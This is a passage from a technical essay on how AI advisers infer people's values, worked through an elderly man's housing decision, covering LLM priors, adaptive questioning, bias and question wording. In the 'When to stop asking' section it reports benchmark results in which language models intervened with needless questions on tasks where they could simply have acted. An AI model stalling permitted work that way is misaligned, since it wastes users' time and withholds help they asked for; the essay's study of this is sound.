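A guess in a single response disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 removed only 0.4% of entries per round, and its profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. GPT-5.4-nano's profile hardly grew because the model replaced most of its entries each round.

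The growth is partly due to the instructions, which told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But the instructions also allowed the models to delete contradicted entries, and no model withdrew an inference because a later message had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for the first time in the seventh round. The pilot used only two fictional users, which is too few to show how often models keep contradicted inferences.

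Stored guesses can also make weak evidence look strong. From the one message about grab rails, an assistant might store three notes: that Tomas worries about falling, that he finds bathing difficult and that he is becoming frail. Suppose the system starts with a 50% probability that he puts safety first and treats each note as twice as likely if he does as if he doesn't. Because all three notes come from one message, the system should update only once, to 67%. If it counts them as separate evidence, it reaches 89%. The notes can also affect which options the assistant looks for.

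### Turning a model's guesses into a prior

The alternative to letting guesses pile up as text is to turn them into numbers that the user's choices can overrule. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, do this for new users, about whom a system has no record of past choices. This is known as the *cold start* problem. Their method has four steps:

1. An LLM receives a description of the choice and, where available, of the person. One prompt describes a woman who commutes and pays her own fare, and asks how many Swiss francs she would pay to save an hour of travel.
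2. A formula turns the answer into a coefficient, the amount that one unit of an attribute adds to or takes away from an option's value. If the cost coefficient per franc is −c, the time coefficient per minute is −c × (value of an hour) / 60. An answer of 30 francs would make a minute count half as much as a franc.
3. The system rescales the coefficients to make them comparable and places a normal distribution, or bell curve, around each. All the curves have the same width, which the researchers set and the LLM does not.
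4. Each time the person chooses between options, Bayes' rule shifts the curves towards coefficients that make the choice more likely.

In Step 1, the researchers asked the LLM about money because a coefficient has no natural unit. An LLM has little basis for choosing a coefficient such as −0.4, but its training data probably includes many examples of people paying to save time. Where prices weren't available, the researchers asked for ratings from −100 to 100 instead.

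Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of choices by real people, covering travel, cars, beer and credit cards. All but one set came from surveys with hypothetical options. With no data on a person's choices, the method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior that centred every coefficient on zero. The largest gain was on journeys in London, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 61.9%. Random guessing among the four ways to travel would have been right 25% of the time, so this comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit.

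The advantage was also short-lived. On three of the seven datasets, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. Priors fitted to other people's choices in the same survey usually did better from the start. By log-loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, the LLM's prior was as informative as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. It is therefore most useful where nobody has collected data yet.

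Giving the LLM details about the person often added little. It raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on the other four, though only one of those drops was statistically significant. That drop, from 65.9% to 62.7%, was on credit cards, where the LLM received the customer's age, gender and income. The details helped most with the London journeys, where they included whether the person had a driving licence, a car in the household or a free travel pass. Those facts limit what someone can do or change what it costs, whereas age and income are only loosely related to taste. Details about car buyers' access to charging didn't fit this pattern, since they didn't help, and neither did details about their attitudes. Still, the results give some reason to expect that knowing whether Tomas can climb his own stairs will help more than knowing his age, 78.

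### The cost of too much confidence

A prior has a centre, its best guess, and a width, which expresses how uncertain that guess is. Suppose, as in the minimax-regret example, that the system is unsure only how to divide 0.7 between independence and safety. Its best guess for independence is 0.15, when the truth is 0.5. Home overtakes the nursing home once the estimate passes about 0.31. Suppose too that each of Tomas's replies points to 0.5, but the system treats a reply as rough evidence with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the prior has a standard deviation of τ, the estimate after n replies is:

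(0.15/τ² + n × 0.5/0.2²) / (1/τ² + n/0.2²)

This treats the weight as normally distributed, which allows impossible negative values but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated weight on independence after one reply | Replies needed before home ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.325 | 1 |

All three priors start with the same wrong guess and would lead to the same advice if Tomas said nothing, but they differ in how many replies it takes to correct them. Few people would answer 14 questions about one attribute, and a system that is already confident may not ask any.

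A wide prior can also lead to the wrong recommendation. Someone whose true weight on independence was 0.15 might give one misleading reply that pointed to 0.5. With the widest prior in the table, the system would then recommend home, and he would lose 20.25 points. But a second reply pointing to 0.15 would bring the estimate down to 0.27 and put the nursing home first again. A wide prior is safer as long as the system asks more than one question.

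LLMs seem to be poor at setting a prior's width. In a test on Swiss travellers, Arcanjo and colleagues asked the LLM for a plausible range around each of its answers. They had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the prior learned as fast as one with their own fixed width. Over six observed choices, log-loss barely improved with the ranges as stated, from 0.883 to 0.842, but fell from 0.853 to 0.624 with the fixed width. Asking the LLM eight times and using the spread of its answers didn't solve the problem, because the spread reflected random variation in its output and was far smaller than the real uncertainty about the traveller.

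An overconfident prior can be worse than an uninformed one. The same researchers tested an earlier method, AutoElicit, in which the LLM supplies both the coefficients and its uncertainty about them. Before any choices were observed, its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets. The researchers had to write their own prompt to adapt AutoElicit to choices between options, so its original design may not fully explain the poor results.

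Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, found a similar problem in a decision closer to Tomas's. An LLM interviewed simulated renters about what they wanted, and the system then learned from their choices between pairs of properties in Madrid. The researchers compared three ways of starting:

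- With direct weights from the LLM, the system ended up ordering 48.8% of pairs correctly, about as well as tossing a coin.
- With a fixed set of weights that the researchers had written by hand and used for everyone, it ordered 60.5% correctly.
- With a ranking of features from the LLM, which the system used to draw random weights, it ordered 61.3% correctly. They adapted this approach from *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024).

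The direct weights did worst even though the LLM had just interviewed the renter, and 25 further comparisons didn't correct the problem. Eichelbeck and colleagues describe the early drop in accuracy as consistent with "overconfident misspecification". The system turned its prior, the starting weights, into five invented comparisons and added them to the same data as the renter's answers, so the learning algorithm treated the system's guesses and the renter's choices alike. This may partly explain the poor results.

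The difference between the ranking and the fixed weights is too small to show that the LLM did better. The test also suited the fixed weights, because they favoured low rents and every simulated renter probably did too. An LLM played the renters from four short character sketches, and the fixed weights might have worked less well for people with less typical tastes. The study still shows that a tailored prior can do more harm than a generic one when the system applies it too literally.

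Informed priors are still worth using when a system has to advise people it knows little about. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) reports that when the system had little history to work with, predictions from text did much better than collaborative filtering, which relies on the choices of similar users. An assistant that ignored everything Tomas had written would waste his time. The results on travel and housing favour using what a user has written to set the centre of the prior, and data on real people's choices to set its width. If no such data exist, the prior should be wide.

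### Tracing and correcting assumptions

A developer can find a bad assumption only if the system records where it came from. Sun and colleagues recommend tagging every stored item as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. They didn't test whether this improves recommendations. For Tomas, the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Source | Status | What the system should do |
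|---|---|---|---|
| Is 78 | His request | Stated | Keep it |
| Wants to avoid stairs while his knee heals | His message in September | Stated, temporary | Ask again after a few months, then delete it |
| Worries about falling | His question about grab rails in March | Inferred from one message | Ask him before using it |
| Puts safety before independence | His age | No evidence about him | Leave it out of the ranking unless he confirms it |

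A chat assistant may also make assumptions that it never writes down. A developer can look for these by submitting Tomas's request with and without his age, or by removing one stored note at a time, and comparing the rankings over several runs. If deleting the note about falling moves the nursing home from first place to last, the recommendation depends on a guess from one message. Removing his age may change what the assistant assumes about his health as well as his values, so the developer should describe his health in both versions.

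Users are in the best position to judge assumptions about themselves. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from people's ChatGPT histories and linked each inference to the messages it was based on. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77.2% of them accurate. They were mostly curious rather than upset. This is consistent with MirageBench, because the tool had long histories to work from and participants judged whether the inferences were true, not whether the evidence supported them.

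Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences misrepresented them. One participant pasted in a job advert, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about the participant. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit. Other inferences were accurate, but the participant didn't want the system to have that information. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, giving them an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. An assistant that suddenly tells Tomas it thinks he is becoming frail may therefore upset him even if it is right. Asking whether the grab rails were for him would be gentler and would test the same assumption.

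Users also need to be able to do more than delete inferences. Participants wanted to correct some and restrict who could use others. They rated their comfort with the AI platform using an inference at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that might act on it. Tomas, for example, might let the assistant remember that he has fallen once but not want a care company to know. The participants were aged 18 to 54 and familiar with AI, so older people making decisions about care may react differently.

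In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a user-controlled layer that goes beyond an editable profile. It would also hold temporary goals, exclusions and limits on what the assistant may do. Users could see which items they stated and which the system inferred, and set how long each item lasts and where it applies. This is a position paper, so it offers no evidence that people would maintain such a layer. The proposal also carries a privacy risk, which the paper acknowledges, because a fuller and more readable profile reveals more if the wrong person sees it.

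Few people would review a profile with 125 entries. A system with explicit weights can select the entries that affect the ranking by changing each assumption and recalculating. If it starts from the weights it inferred for Tomas, doubles the weight on cost to 0.2 and shrinks the others in proportion, the nursing home still ranks first. If it instead moves weight from safety to independence, home ranks first once independence passes about 0.3. The system should therefore ask him about independence and safety before cost.

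Expiry dates would help with assumptions that nobody reviews. A note about a healing knee should expire within months, while one about a lifelong dislike of being told what to do can reasonably be kept longer. Inferred assumptions should expire sooner than ones the user stated, because the user may never have known about them and so had no chance to correct them.

Developers can test whether a prior is wide enough by comparing it with the choices of real people. If the system gives ranges that should contain a person's weight on independence 80% of the time, they should contain that weight for about 80 people in 100. If they contain it for only 30, the ranges are too narrow, and the developer should widen them before the system uses them to advise anyone. The sample has to include people with unusual values, or the ranges may look adequate on average while excluding someone like Tomas.

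## Choosing which questions to ask

A prior affects the advice Tomas would get before he has said anything, and it also shapes what the system asks him and so what it can find out. In adaptive questioning, a system scores every question it could ask under its current beliefs, asks the one with the highest score, updates its beliefs with the answer and repeats. Few people will sit through a long questionnaire, so each question needs to be useful. Because the scores depend on the system's current beliefs, a system that is wrong about Tomas can also be wrong about which questions are worth asking him.

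### Expected information gain

The usual score is *expected information gain*, the amount by which the system expects an answer to change its beliefs:

EIG(x) = Σ p(θ) × p(y | x, θ) × log₂ [p(θ | x, y) / p(θ)]

Here x is a question, y a possible answer and θ a profile the person might have. The system's current probability for a profile is p(θ), and p(θ | x, y) is its probability after the person answers. The sum covers every combination of profile and answer. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) calls this the dominant criterion for adaptive experiments in many fields, especially the behavioural sciences. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

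An equivalent calculation that is easier to follow starts with the system's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain given the person's profile. Suppose the system considers only two profiles for Tomas: his true weights, which put independence first, and the safety-first weights it inferred earlier. It gives the independence-first profile a probability of 5%. It could ask whether he would accept a higher risk of falling to run his own day. Someone who puts independence first would say yes with a probability of 90%, and someone who puts safety first with a probability of 10%.

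The system therefore assigns a yes a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, so its uncertainty about the answer is 0.58 bits. Even if it knew his profile, one answer in ten would differ from the one the profile predicts, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain. The question would provide the difference on average, about 0.12 bits of information about his profile. If the system had started with a 50% probability for each profile, the same question would have provided 0.53 bits.

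Suppose the system could instead ask whether Tomas would rather spend his savings on care or keep them. It assigns each answer a probability of 50% and treats a reply as 80% reliable. A reply would provide an expected 0.28 bits of information, so the system asks this question first.

| Question | Belief before asking | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5% that he puts independence first | 0.12 bits |
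| Independence | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Budget | 50% that he would rather spend | 0.28 bits |
| Budget, again | 80%, after one answer | 0.18 bits |
| Budget, a third time | 94%, after two matching answers | 0.07 bits |

If Tomas gives the same answer about his budget twice, the independence question finally scores higher. But most systems have more than two topics to cover. With two more topics as uncertain as his budget and a limit of five questions, the system would never ask about independence.

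The formula has worked correctly here, so the error comes from the prior. But it is unusually hard to detect, because the system doesn't collect the evidence that would expose it.

### Information that could change the advice

Information gain measures any change in belief, whether or not it matters to the decision. Doubling the weight on cost would still leave the nursing home ranked first, so the system could learn a good deal about Tomas's attitude to his savings and still recommend the same home.

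The system could instead score a question by how much the answer should improve the recommendation. With the two profiles above, the recommendation switches from the nursing home to his own home once the probability of "independence first" passes 45%. A yes to the independence question raises that probability only from 5% to about 32%. No single answer would change the recommendation, so a system that looks only one question ahead would give the question a score of zero.

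But a second yes would raise the probability to about 81%. The system assigns only a 5% probability to two yeses in a row, but if it got them, it would estimate a gain of 15.4 points from switching to home. Averaged over all possible answers, planning for both questions gains about 0.8 points.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, designed a system that infers a person's values from choices between pairs of options and plans several questions ahead. The number of possible question sequences grows too fast to check them all, so the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising ones. In tests on real and synthetic datasets, it reduced uncertainty more than simpler rules did with the same number of questions. But it aims to reduce uncertainty over the whole sequence, so it could still ask about things that don't affect the final choice.

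Looking ahead also relies on the prior, so an overconfident system underestimates the questions that could correct it. The system values the two independence questions at 0.8 points because, under its prior, Tomas probably puts safety first. But he would say yes to both with probability 0.81 and avoid a loss of 23.5 points, so the questions are actually worth about 19 points to him.

### Recovering from a wrong prior

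Once the system has asked Tomas about independence, it can correct itself quickly. His first yes makes another question about it worth 0.47 bits, more than the budget question, so the system asks one. A second yes brings the probability to 81% and a third to 97%. These figures assume that each answer is fresh evidence. If the system asks the same thing three times in slightly different words, Tomas may misread it the same way each time.

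Recovery also requires that the system has not ruled out the user's true profile. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a profile by how well the profile explains the answers, so a profile that starts at zero stays at zero. A system can also reduce a profile to zero during the conversation by treating an answer as infallible. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) describes this problem in a method that keeps only the weights consistent with every choice so far. Each question splits the remaining weights roughly in half, and the answer eliminates one half.

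Suppose Tomas's true weight on independence is 0.5. The system has established only that this weight is between 0.1 and 0.5, and that his weights on independence and safety add up to 0.7. It asks a question that separates independence weights above 0.3 from those below. If Tomas misunderstands and answers wrongly, the system keeps only the range from 0.1 to 0.3, where the nursing home always ranks first. Later answers can only narrow that range, so the system's estimate can get no closer to the true weight than 0.3.

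In simulations, this method was more accurate than random questions when people made few errors, but not when they made many. Toubia and colleagues changed it to allow for some chance that each answer is wrong. An answer then makes the weights on one side less likely without eliminating them. The revised method can also start from an informative prior. In simulations, it did better where the original had been weak, and a field experiment with over 2,200 wine consumers also gave promising results.

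### When no profile fits

More good questions can correct a wrong prior, but they can't correct a misspecified model. In the earlier variation where Tomas wants his family nearby mainly when a home is unsafe, suppose the difference between the farthest and closest home is worth 40 points to him if the homes are unsafe and 10 if they are safe. The system's model has only one number for closeness. If it asks about safe and unsafe homes equally often, it will settle near 25 and be wrong by about 15 points either way. If the scores it uses to choose questions favour unsafe homes, it will settle near 40, become more certain of that number with each further question about unsafe homes, and overvalue closeness by 30 points in every safe home.

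Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy *active learning bias*. It arises when the questions a system chooses don't represent the decisions it has to predict. To test it, Sloman and colleagues generated 200 gambles that a simulated person could accept or refuse. Each gamble offered some chance of a gain and otherwise a loss. The system used a simple version of expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. It had to learn one number, which determined how the appeal of money grew with the amount.

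In each of 1,000 runs, the system asked 100 questions, and the researchers measured how well it predicted choices across all 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random questions both led to nearly the best possible predictions, but adaptive questions did so faster.

The researchers then simulated people who followed prospect theory, which better describes how people choose between gambles. These simulated people distorted probabilities and gave losses up to twice the weight of gains, and no setting of the system's one number could reproduce this behavior. Adaptive questions now led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. The bias was generally larger when the model differed more from the people it described, although this relationship was weaker than in the simpler tests.

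Those simpler tests help to explain the result. When the system fitted a straight line to data from a curve, adaptive questions again did worse than random ones. In a model of this type, the best sequence of questions doesn't depend on the answers, so the system could have chosen every question in advance. The answers would not have led it to ask more about the places where the line fitted badly.

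The gamble experiment favours random questions in one respect, because the researchers drew them from the same 200 gambles they used for scoring. A system helping Tomas would have to draw its random questions from homes he might realistically consider, or they could be as unrepresentative as the adaptive ones. The simulated people also answered 100 questions each, far more than Tomas would put up with, and the effect may differ in a short conversation.

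Sloman and colleagues also found that a system shows less of this bias if it assumes that people's answers are noisier than they are. In the straight-line tests, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise removed the bias, even when the system asked the same questions it would have asked without the increase. Almost all the benefit therefore came from drawing weaker conclusions from each answer. In a test on yes-or-no outcomes, assuming more noise reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

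That protection makes the system slower to correct a wrong prior. If it treats Tomas's answers about independence as 70% reliable rather than 90%, it needs four yes answers instead of two before it recommends home. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and would prefer that developers start with a better model where they can.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that questions optimised for a wrong model can be ineffective or even counterproductive. It treats the problem as a max–min decision, aiming for the best result in the worst case both when choosing questions and when drawing conclusions from the answers.

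### The dispute over biased estimates

Marketing researchers had already argued about whether adaptive questions distort estimates even when the model is right. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, examined a widely used program for conjoint analysis. This method infers how much people value each feature of a product from their comparisons of whole products. The program shows a person two products that it estimates are almost equally attractive to them, asks how strongly they prefer one, and uses the answer to choose the next pair.

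The problem is *endogeneity*, which here means that errors in earlier answers influence which questions come later. A pair may look evenly matched only because an earlier answer was wrong. So when the program picks the pair with the smallest predicted difference, the real difference is larger on average than predicted. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

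*Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis, Appendix* (2004) derives the bias for a case with two features. Tomas can serve as an example, with true weights of 50 for independence and 20 for safety, out of 100. The system asks how much more he values independence than safety. The true answer is 30, but suppose he is equally likely to overstate or understate it by 40, a large error chosen to make the effect easy to see. The system then asks directly about whichever feature looks less important, and he answers accurately.

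| First answer | Next question | Estimate for independence | Estimate for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (40 too high) | Safety, answer 20 | 20 + 70 = 90 | 20 |
| −10 (40 too low) | Independence, answer 50 | 50 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| Average | | 70 | 40 |

Both averages are 20 points too high. This doubles the true value for safety but adds only 40% for independence, so safety is overstated relative to independence. If the system had always asked about safety second, both estimates would have been right on average.

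Real errors are smaller, and so is the bias. Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 people answering 20 questions about a laptop bag. The estimates were 18% too high for the least valued feature and 12% too high for the most valued. When they kept the program's questions but generated fresh errors for the answers, the bias disappeared, which is good evidence for their explanation. They also compared 80 real people who answered the program's questions with 88 who answered a fixed set. The program's estimates were 42% larger on average, but the groups were small and made up of different people, and other influences could have contributed.

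They object to asking people to rate how strongly they prefer one of two nearly equal options, not to adaptive questioning in general. They found no significant bias in an adaptive method that asked people only to choose between options.

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that once the data are in, an analyst can ignore how the questions came about. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data can reveal about a person's values is in the likelihood, the probability of the data given those values. For two questions, that probability is:

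P(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ | θ) = Q(x₁) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × Q(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, θ)

The rule for choosing questions, Q, uses only earlier questions and answers, which the analyst already has, and doesn't depend on the person's true values θ. Q is therefore the same for every candidate profile and cancels out when the analyst compares profiles.

In the example with Tomas, the biased estimates came from adding and subtracting his answers as if they were exact. Suppose his first answer is 70 and he then rates safety at 20. An analyst who knows that the first answer is either 40 too high or 40 too low would conclude that independence is worth either 50 or 130. Weights can't add up to more than 100, so it must be 50. The same reasoning gives the right answer in the other row of the table, with no need to correct for the choice of the second question.

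The reply has conditions, which Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, set out for recommender systems and adaptive surveys:

- The likelihood must match the way the answers actually arose.
- The opening questions must not depend on the person's values in a way the data leave out.
- The analysis must include every answer that influenced a later question.

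Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia's simulation violated the last condition. The program had used people's initial ratings of each feature to choose its questions, but the analysis left those ratings out.

A chat assistant could easily do the same. If it chooses its first question based on a conversation from March, but then estimates Tomas's weights from today's answers alone, it has discarded part of the evidence. In a follow-up, *A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models*, Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva acknowledge that using each person's entire history may not be feasible. In their earlier simulations, though, the bias from missing the opening questions shrank as people made more choices.

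Much of the dispute is about what each side wants from an estimate. Hauser and Toubia ask whether it would be right on average if the same person went through the process many times. Liu, Otter and Allenby ask what an analyst should conclude from the answers actually given. Danaf and colleagues explain that estimates that meet the conditions may still be biased in small samples but approach the true values as data accumulate. The reply is convincing as a rule for analysing data, but it is less reassuring for someone who will answer only six questions before moving house.

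Using Bayesian updating and keeping every answer does not protect a system against misspecification. In Sloman and colleagues' gamble experiment, the system did both, but its likelihood did not describe how the simulated people chose, and adaptive questions did worse than random ones.

The dispute also matters to anyone who uses one group's answers as a prior for the next. When a system asks people mainly about the attributes they seem to value less, a simple average of their answers will be too low. In a simulation of people with varied tastes, Hauser and Toubia found that such averages were 41% lower than averages from a fixed set of questions.

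### When to stop asking

A system can stop asking about Tomas's values when the remaining uncertainty no longer affects what it should do. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, state this as a rule with three outcomes:

- **Act** if at least one option is acceptable under every set of preferences the person might have.
- **Ask** if each possible set of preferences has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable under all of them.
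- **Relax** if no option meets the fixed requirements, by proposing the smallest permitted change.

If the system is unsure only whether to give cost a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, it can act without asking, because the same home ranks first either way. If it is unsure whether Tomas puts independence or safety first, it should ask, because the answer changes which home is best. If he insists on staying at home with a carer awake every night, but the budget covers only three nights a week, asking about his values won't help. The system should suggest a change, such as using an alarm on the other four nights.

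Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 tasks of this kind, which covered allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. The tasks came in pairs that shared a source of uncertainty but differed in whether the model needed to intervene by asking a question or proposing a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right step 92.6% of the time. Both it and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 recognised most cases that needed intervention, but they also intervened unnecessarily. Tasks where the model could simply have acted accounted for 303 of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551.

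On a subset of 2,160 tasks, spelling out what the response had to contain raised Claude's accuracy from 85.7% to 90.6%. Also asking for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference, raised it to 94.2%. The same changes raised Astra's accuracy from 92.6% to 94.6% and then to 97.6%. A developer could apply this by having an assistant name the best home under each plausible profile before it decides whether to ask Tomas more questions.

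In the tasks with uncertain preferences, the researchers hid one comparison and left two possible rankings, so the models did not have to work out which preferences were in doubt. An assistant advising Tomas has to decide which profiles are possible. If it has already ruled out "independence first", the nursing home is best under every remaining profile, so under the rule it should act without asking. The researchers mostly found models asking too many questions, but their benchmark could not detect when a model asked too few because it had already ruled out a profile.

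Stopping rules based on probability have the same weakness. Suppose a developer lets the system stop asking questions once the expected regret of its recommendation falls below 2 points. With a 5% probability that Tomas puts independence first, the expected regret of recommending the nursing home is 0.05 × 23.5, or about 1.2 points, so the system stops before it has asked him anything.

A more cautious rule would use the largest regret under any profile with a probability of at least 1%. At 5%, "independence first" counts in full, so the possible regret is 23.5 points and the system has to ask. A single no would lower the profile's probability to 0.6% and end the questions, so someone who really puts safety first would spend little time answering. Tomas would have to say yes four times in a row before the system could exclude the safety-first profile and recommend home. The rule still isn't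 safe, because he would mistakenly answer no to the first question one time in ten. For a decision as serious as moving house, the system should ask for a second answer before it drops a profile that would reverse its advice.

### Reserving questions to test the model

A system that chooses every question by its current beliefs has no independent check on them. Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory questions, and developers can use these as a test by reserving a few that the usual score does not select. Before Tomas answers one, the system records the probability it assigns to each answer. His answer can then both test those predictions and update the profile. Asking about independence before budget, for instance, would give up only about 0.16 bits of expected information.

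Developers can choose reserved questions at random or design them to challenge the system's current belief about Tomas's values. Random questions, drawn from realistic pairs of homes, give a fair estimate of how well the system predicts his choices. Questions designed to challenge the belief are better at finding a particular mistake. To write one, the system takes the most plausible alternative profile that would change its advice and looks for a pair of homes that this profile and the current one would rank differently. Because these questions target likely weak points, the error rate on them isn't a fair estimate of the system's overall accuracy.

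With a 5% prior probability on "independence first", the system would predict only a one-in-20 chance that Tomas says yes to two independence questions. Two yeses are therefore a reason to reconsider the prior, but they could also be due to chance. Results from many users are more informative. If the system predicts that 14% of users will say yes to a reserved independence question and 30% do, then about a quarter of them put independence first, not 5%. The developer should then correct the prior for everyone.

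Reserved questions can also help distinguish a wrong prior from misspecification. If only the prior is wrong, the system's predictions should improve as answers come in. If the model can't represent the person's values, the errors will level off and may cluster. In the example about closeness to family, the system would keep predicting badly for safe homes however many questions it asked about unsafe ones. Inconsistent answers can also keep the error rate high, so the developer should repeat a few questions to see how often people contradict themselves.

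Two or three reserved questions won't reveal such a pattern for Tomas alone, so the developer needs to look for it across users, or in simulations that include people whose values the model can't represent. If adaptive questions predict those people's choices worse than random ones do, the model needs changing, for example by letting the value of closeness depend on safety. Until then, the system can describe the leading homes to Tomas in full and ask which he would choose, because his answer won't depend on whether his values fit a weighted sum.

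## Wording questions and interpreting answers

Suppose the system is right to ask Tomas about help at night, because his answer could change which home ranks first. It still has to word the question and turn his reply into new weights. If its model of his values already puts safety first, it may ask, "How much night nursing do you need?" Tomas thinks he needs none, but the question asks for an amount, so he says one night a week would probably do. The system then records a need for night nursing and raises the weight on safety, even though his answer largely reflects the assumption in its question.

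### Questions that assume a need

The question about night nursing has a presupposition, something the listener has to accept to answer as asked. Tomas could object that he needs no nursing, but many people won't correct a polite question.

Human interviewers make the same mistake. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) had participants choose questions to test whether a person they were going to interview was an extravert or, for other participants, an introvert. In all four studies, participants preferred to ask for evidence that supported the idea they were testing. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, add that a leading question can mislead anyone who overhears it, because listeners assume that the questioner had a reason to ask. Tomas's daughter could read the conversation later and conclude that someone had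 assessed him as needing a nurse.

A developer can detect this fault without knowing Tomas's values. Under Bayes' rule, the probability the system gives an assumption now must equal the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose the system gives "safety first" a probability of 50%, and would raise that to 60% if Tomas said one or two nights, 75% if he said three to five, and 90% if he said every night. Every answer would raise the probability, so the weighted average can't be 50%, and the system must be misinterpreting at least one answer. "One or two nights" should probably have lowered the probability.

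Wording can also bias an answer by mentioning the drawbacks of only one option. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll from January 2003 in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43% did. Tomas might likewise say yes when asked if he wants to stay at home, but no if the question adds that he could lie on the floor until the morning carer arrives. A fair question would mention what he could lose under each option.

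Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. Pew Research Center reports that this tendency, called *acquiescence bias*, is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and stronger still when an interviewer is present. Pew recommends asking people to choose between two statements instead of asking whether they agree with one.

Tests with simulated users can easily miss these effects. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM to ask about film tastes, starting with general questions such as which genres a person likes. A second LLM played the user. It answered from a full written profile and was told to reply "I don't know" if the profile didn't cover the question. This is a reasonable test of whether the questions cover the profile, but a respondent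 with a profile has little reason to give in to a leading question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models leaned towards answering "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. An LLM playing Tomas may therefore resist a wording that would sway him, so developers need to test wordings on people.

### Menus that leave out the real concern

A list of answers can mislead a system even when the question is neutral. After the 2008 presidential election, a poll asked American voters which issue had mattered most to them. Some heard five options and could add their own, while others had to answer in their own words. Pew Research Center reports that 58% of the first group chose the economy, while 35% of the second named it. Only 8% of the first group added their own answer, even though they all could, while 43% of the second gave an answer that wasn't on the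 list.

Suppose the system asks Tomas to compare safety, closeness to family and cost, but leaves out independence because it assumes he cares little about it. He answers honestly, and the system correctly interprets his answers to mean that safety and family matter equally to him and that each matters twice as much as cost. It sets the weights at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The nursing home then scores 82, the flat 60 and his own home 54. The relative weights of those three attributes are correct, yet the system recommends the nursing home by a wider margin than it did with the wrong weights in the original example.

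Developers like menus because people find them easy to answer. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), one LLM questioner is instructed to offer set levels, such as "brief/moderate/detailed". Set levels are harmless for choosing the length of an answer, as they were used there, but less so for choosing a home. A fixed list of yes-or-no questions is also a menu, because it determines which topics come up. The questions about homes in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) cover budget, location, bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and whether the buyer wants a detached house. A buyer who couldn't climb stairs would have to mention this unprompted.

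Open questions can also miss things people value. In Pew Research Center's *Where Americans Find Meaning in Life*, only 5% of people mentioned pets or animals when they described what made their lives meaningful. When a separate survey listed 15 possible sources of meaning, 45% said that caring for pets gave them "a great deal" of meaning. The two figures measure different things, since people can value their pets highly without thinking of them first. But a system that relied only on open answers would infer that few people would mind a home that bans dogs.

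### How a system turns choices into values

Once Tomas has answered, the system needs a *response model*, which gives the probability of each answer for every set of values he might have. The usual choice is the logit model, also known in preference learning as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(xᵢ) = exp(β × V(xᵢ)) / [exp(β × V(x₁)) + … + exp(β × V(xₙ))]

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability that the person chooses option xᵢ from the n options, and V is its value to that person. The number β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. The choice is random when β is zero and almost always the best option when β is large.

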